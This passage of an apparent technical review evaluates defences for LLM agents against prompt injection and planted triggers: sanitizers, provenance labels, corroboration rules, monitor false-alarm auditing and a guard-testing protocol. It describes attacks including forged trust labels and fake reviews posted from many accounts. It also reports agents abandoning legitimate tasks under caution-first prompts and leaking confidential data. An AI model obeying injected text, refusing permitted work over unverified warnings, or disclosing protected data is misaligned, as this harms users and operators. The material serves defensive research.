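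PISanitizer removes instructions from a text without using a detector. It tells a small language model to follow any instruction in the text, lets it produce one token, and measures which words most influenced that token. Those words probably belong to an instruction, so the software deletes them before the main model reads the text.

The table compares it with three other methods. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injections, and DataFilter is a model trained to filter them out. The first two columns of figures show the main model's performance on clean texts, from 0 to 1. The last shows how often an attack combining several standard tricks succeeded.

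| Method | HotpotQA questions, clean | Finding a passage, clean | Attack success on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 0.59 | 1.00 | 53% |
| DataFilter | 0.48 | 0.33 | 27% |
| PromptLocate | 0.46 | 0.27 | 5% |
| PISanitizer | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1% |

PromptLocate stopped most attacks but ruined performance on the passage-finding task, because it removed legitimate text from pages that its detector had wrongly flagged. It also took nearly 13 minutes per clean text, compared with about 10 seconds for the model without a defence. PISanitizer added about 1.8 seconds on average.

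PISanitizer removed less than one token from the average clean text. When a text contained an attack, about a fifth of the tokens PISanitizer removed were legitimate, and it left about a tenth of the injected ones. These errors mattered most for code, where the score fell from 0.42 on clean text to 0.37 under attack. Geng and colleagues tested their own method, so independent results may be less favourable.

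PISanitizer would probably remove a clumsy injection that a current agent ignores, because its small model is prompted to follow every instruction. It would probably leave a meaningless word sequence in place, since that contains no instruction to follow. A guard that then screened the cleaned page could still reject it because of the sequence.

#### When to keep the page

Removal is never perfect, so an operator has to weigh the page's value against the remaining danger. Let *v* be the value of the page to the user, *r* the chance that an attack still works after the removal, and *h* the harm if it does. Keeping the page is worthwhile when

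*v* > *r* × *h*.

Jia and colleagues found that removing the text PromptLocate had identified reduced attack success on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, from 92% to 5% on Slack messaging tasks and from 65% to 0% on banking tasks. With *r* at 5%, the page is worth keeping if its value is more than 5% of the possible harm. This will usually be true for an agent that only compares spreadsheet libraries, but may not be for one that can transfer money.

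Labelling each passage as the page owner's or a user's can reduce how much the system has to remove, because a flag on a comment need not then count against the documentation above it. The labels take up little space and delete nothing, but the software has to add them before it converts the page to plain text, since the conversion removes the markup that identifies the comments. On a wiki or a shared document, the owner and strangers may have written parts of the same sentence, so the software would need the edit history to label them.

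### Checking a warning before acting on it

A label helps only if the agent uses it. Xiao tested a rule based on provenance, meaning who wrote a text and how far that author should be trusted. Each record carried a label showing its source's level of trust. The agent was told not to stop solely because of a warning from an unverified source. It had to look for confirmation in an official record or in the content itself, and carry on if it found none.

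The table shows how many of the 15 document tasks and 16 publishing tasks the agents completed despite a false warning, with their normal prompt, with the "caution-first" prompt described earlier, and with the provenance-aware rule.

| Model | Document tasks: normal / cautious / provenance-aware | Publishing tasks: normal / cautious / provenance-aware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% / 27% / 100% | 69% / 19% / 75% |
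| GPT-5.4 | 67% / 33% / 73% | 50% / 31% / 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 13% / 100% | 81% / 38% / 75% |

The rule raised completion of the document tasks from 13–33% under the cautious prompt to 73–100%. Its gains over the normal prompt were much smaller, with DeepSeek completing three more document tasks, GPT-5.4 one more and Gemini no more. On the publishing tasks, DeepSeek completed one more, GPT-5.4 two fewer and Gemini one fewer, but differences that small could be chance. The rule therefore mainly helps agents whose operators have told them to stop at any sign of risk.

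An attacker might try to forge the label. When Xiao marked the false warning as official but left the real records unchanged, DeepSeek held back on 0% of document tasks, GPT-5.4 on 20% and Gemini on 7%. With honest labels, the figures were 0%, 27% and 0%. Some agents evidently checked the records as well as the label. On the publishing tasks, forgery made Gemini hold back more often (38%, up from 25%) and the other two slightly less often.

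When the official records themselves showed that the document was on hold, agents held back in 93% to 100% of the document tasks, which was correct given those records. Someone who posts a comment can't normally change such records, but a wiki editor sometimes can, because they may be able to edit the article that the agent would check.

An agent that learns to discount warnings may also discount a true one. Xiao therefore included tasks with confidential personal data and an unverified note saying the data was confidential. The agent should have protected the data whoever wrote the note. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek leaked data once under the provenance-aware rule and never under its normal prompt, while GPT-5.4 never leaked any. On seven publishing tasks, leaks under the rule fell from three to two for DeepSeek and from four to one for Gemini, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4.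 The rule did not clearly cause more leaks, but agents following it disclosed data in 6 of the 21 publishing runs.

The experiment also gave the agents correct labels. A deployed system would have to work out who wrote each passage and stop outsiders from adding their own labels.

#### Asking for a second source

Zendel and colleagues added a corroboration rule to the agent's instructions. The agent must treat a safety claim as unverified if it appears in only a small minority of sources, or if the accounts behind it resemble each other in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention such a claim but must find independent support before ruling out a company.

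The researchers tested the rule on three models and three kinds of travel service, with 450 answers in total. The share of answers that recommended the attacker's fictitious company fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. It fell from 64.7% to 0.7% for Grok 4.3, from 52.7% to 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 88.0% to 8.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Agents still cited the invented hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they ruled out a legitimate company in 4.0%, compared with 90.9% without the rule.

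The attacker in this test did not know about the rule. An attacker who did could post the same claim from many accounts, in different words and on several sites, but this would take more work. If an agent treated anything below a tenth of the reviews as a small minority, an attacker would need 14 fake reviews on a page with 120 genuine ones, whereas four were often enough against agents without the rule.

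Under the rule, a true warning also needs a second source before the agent acts on it. If only one diver has reported a faulty air tank, the agent may keep recommending the diving centre until somebody else complains. The agent can still mention the report, so the user may learn of the danger anyway. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how agents with the rule treat genuine hazards.

#### What the agent needs from the guard

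Neither rule can help if the guard blocks the page and returns only an error, because the agent then has no warning to check. The guard would have to report which part of the page it flagged and whether a user wrote it. It doesn't need to repeat the passage, which might contain a working attack.

With that information, an agent could look for another source on the same product before turning to a rival. If a comment has blocked a library's documentation page, the agent could read the documentation in the project's repository. It could also tell the user that it couldn't read the page. These steps require extra searches and some of the user's attention, and no published study appears to have tested whether they keep agents from switching products.

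### Finding false alarms afterwards

Operators can also review a guard's alarms later and correct its mistakes. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that judge the record of an agent's actions. In four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. The monitors' scores barely separated false alarms from genuine ones, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

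Their method ranks the alarms so that human reviewers see the most likely false alarms first. It is trained on 40 runs that people have confirmed as safe and that raised no alarm, along with a collection of alarms that nobody has checked. Because the reviewers are looking for safe runs that did raise an alarm, the method adjusts these safe examples to look more like alarms. It also avoids treating every alarm as evidence of danger. It then combines the rankings of several models trained this way.

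The test contained 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. A reviewer with time to check 27 alarms would find about 13 false ones by choosing at random, 12 by following the monitors' scores, 18 by asking a small language model to judge the runs again, and about 23 by using the new method. In a larger collection of 4,054 alarms, checking the top 5% ranked by the new method found 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the best single earlier method in that test.

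Even with a good ranking, reviewing flagged pages takes a lot of time. The classifier in the deployed browser agent described earlier flagged roughly 603,000 pages in about a year. Reviewing 5% of them at two minutes each would take about 1,000 hours. The review also comes too late for the user who has already received an answer. It helps later users only if somebody restores the page or gets the comment deleted, because the method of Yan and colleagues does not overturn the monitor's decisions.

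Planted triggers may be especially hard to find by reviewing flagged runs in order of their similarity to confirmed safe runs. A run that includes a page with attack-like text looks less like the safe runs than an ordinary false alarm does, so it might end up near the end of the queue. A reviewer who reaches it may also mark the alarm as correct, because the planted text really was hostile. The reviewer would have to record separately whether the user lost a legitimate source.

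The page's history could provide a clue with less work. If a page has passed the guard for months and fails after somebody adds a comment, the system can check whether the earlier version still passes. The operator would have to store old copies or at least a record of each passage. This wouldn't help with a page that already contained the trigger on the agent's first visit.

### How to test a guard for this weakness

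An operator can measure the weakness by planting passages in pages known to be good. Each page should have three versions: one with a harmless comment, one with a trigger of about the same length, and one with a working injection, all in the same place. The harmless comment shows whether the guard reacts to the trigger or only to the extra text. Zendel and colleagues used similar matched controls, with the same number of reviews in the same positions.

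The main result would be the source-level false-positive rate:

(pages accepted with the harmless comment but rejected with the trigger) / (pages accepted with the harmless comment).

Developers should report it alongside the detection rate and the ordinary false-positive rate. The invented figures in the table show why the two usual measures are not enough.

| System | Attacks caught | Clean pages rejected | Good pages rejected because of a planted trigger |
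|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guard, drops the page | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Strong guard, removes the passage and rechecks | 95% | 2% | 6% |
| Weak guard, drops the page | 40% | 2% | 40% |

The two systems with the strong guard have the same values in the first two columns, but an outsider could get nearly every page rejected by one and hardly any by the other. The weak guard misses most attacks, which is the only reason it looks safer than the strong guard that drops pages.

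Besides checking acceptance, the test should include questions that the agent can answer only from the owner's text, because a system might accept a page after deleting most of it. The version with the working injection shows how many attacks get through after the removal. Without that version, a developer could get a perfect source-level score by ignoring everything in the comments.

Some planted passages may never reach the guard. Xiao put a unique marker in each false warning and counted a task only if the marker appeared in a tool's response. The same check would keep an agent from getting credit for resisting text it never fetched.

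The pages should vary in length and type. Triggers should appear near the top and near the bottom, both in a single comment and spread over several. With 300 test pages, a system that rejects none could still have a true rejection rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing five guards on 300 pages, with three versions and two positions each, takes 9,000 verdicts, which is affordable for most guards. Researchers can run all the tests on private copies, so no live page has to carry a trigger, and they can publish the rejection rates without the trigger texts.

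In a final stage, researchers would give the agent a search task in which a good page competes with several rivals. They would run each task once with the harmless comment and once with the trigger, and record whether the agent stops, finds the same information elsewhere or recommends a rival. As in the worked chain, only the difference between the two runs counts as the attack's effect.
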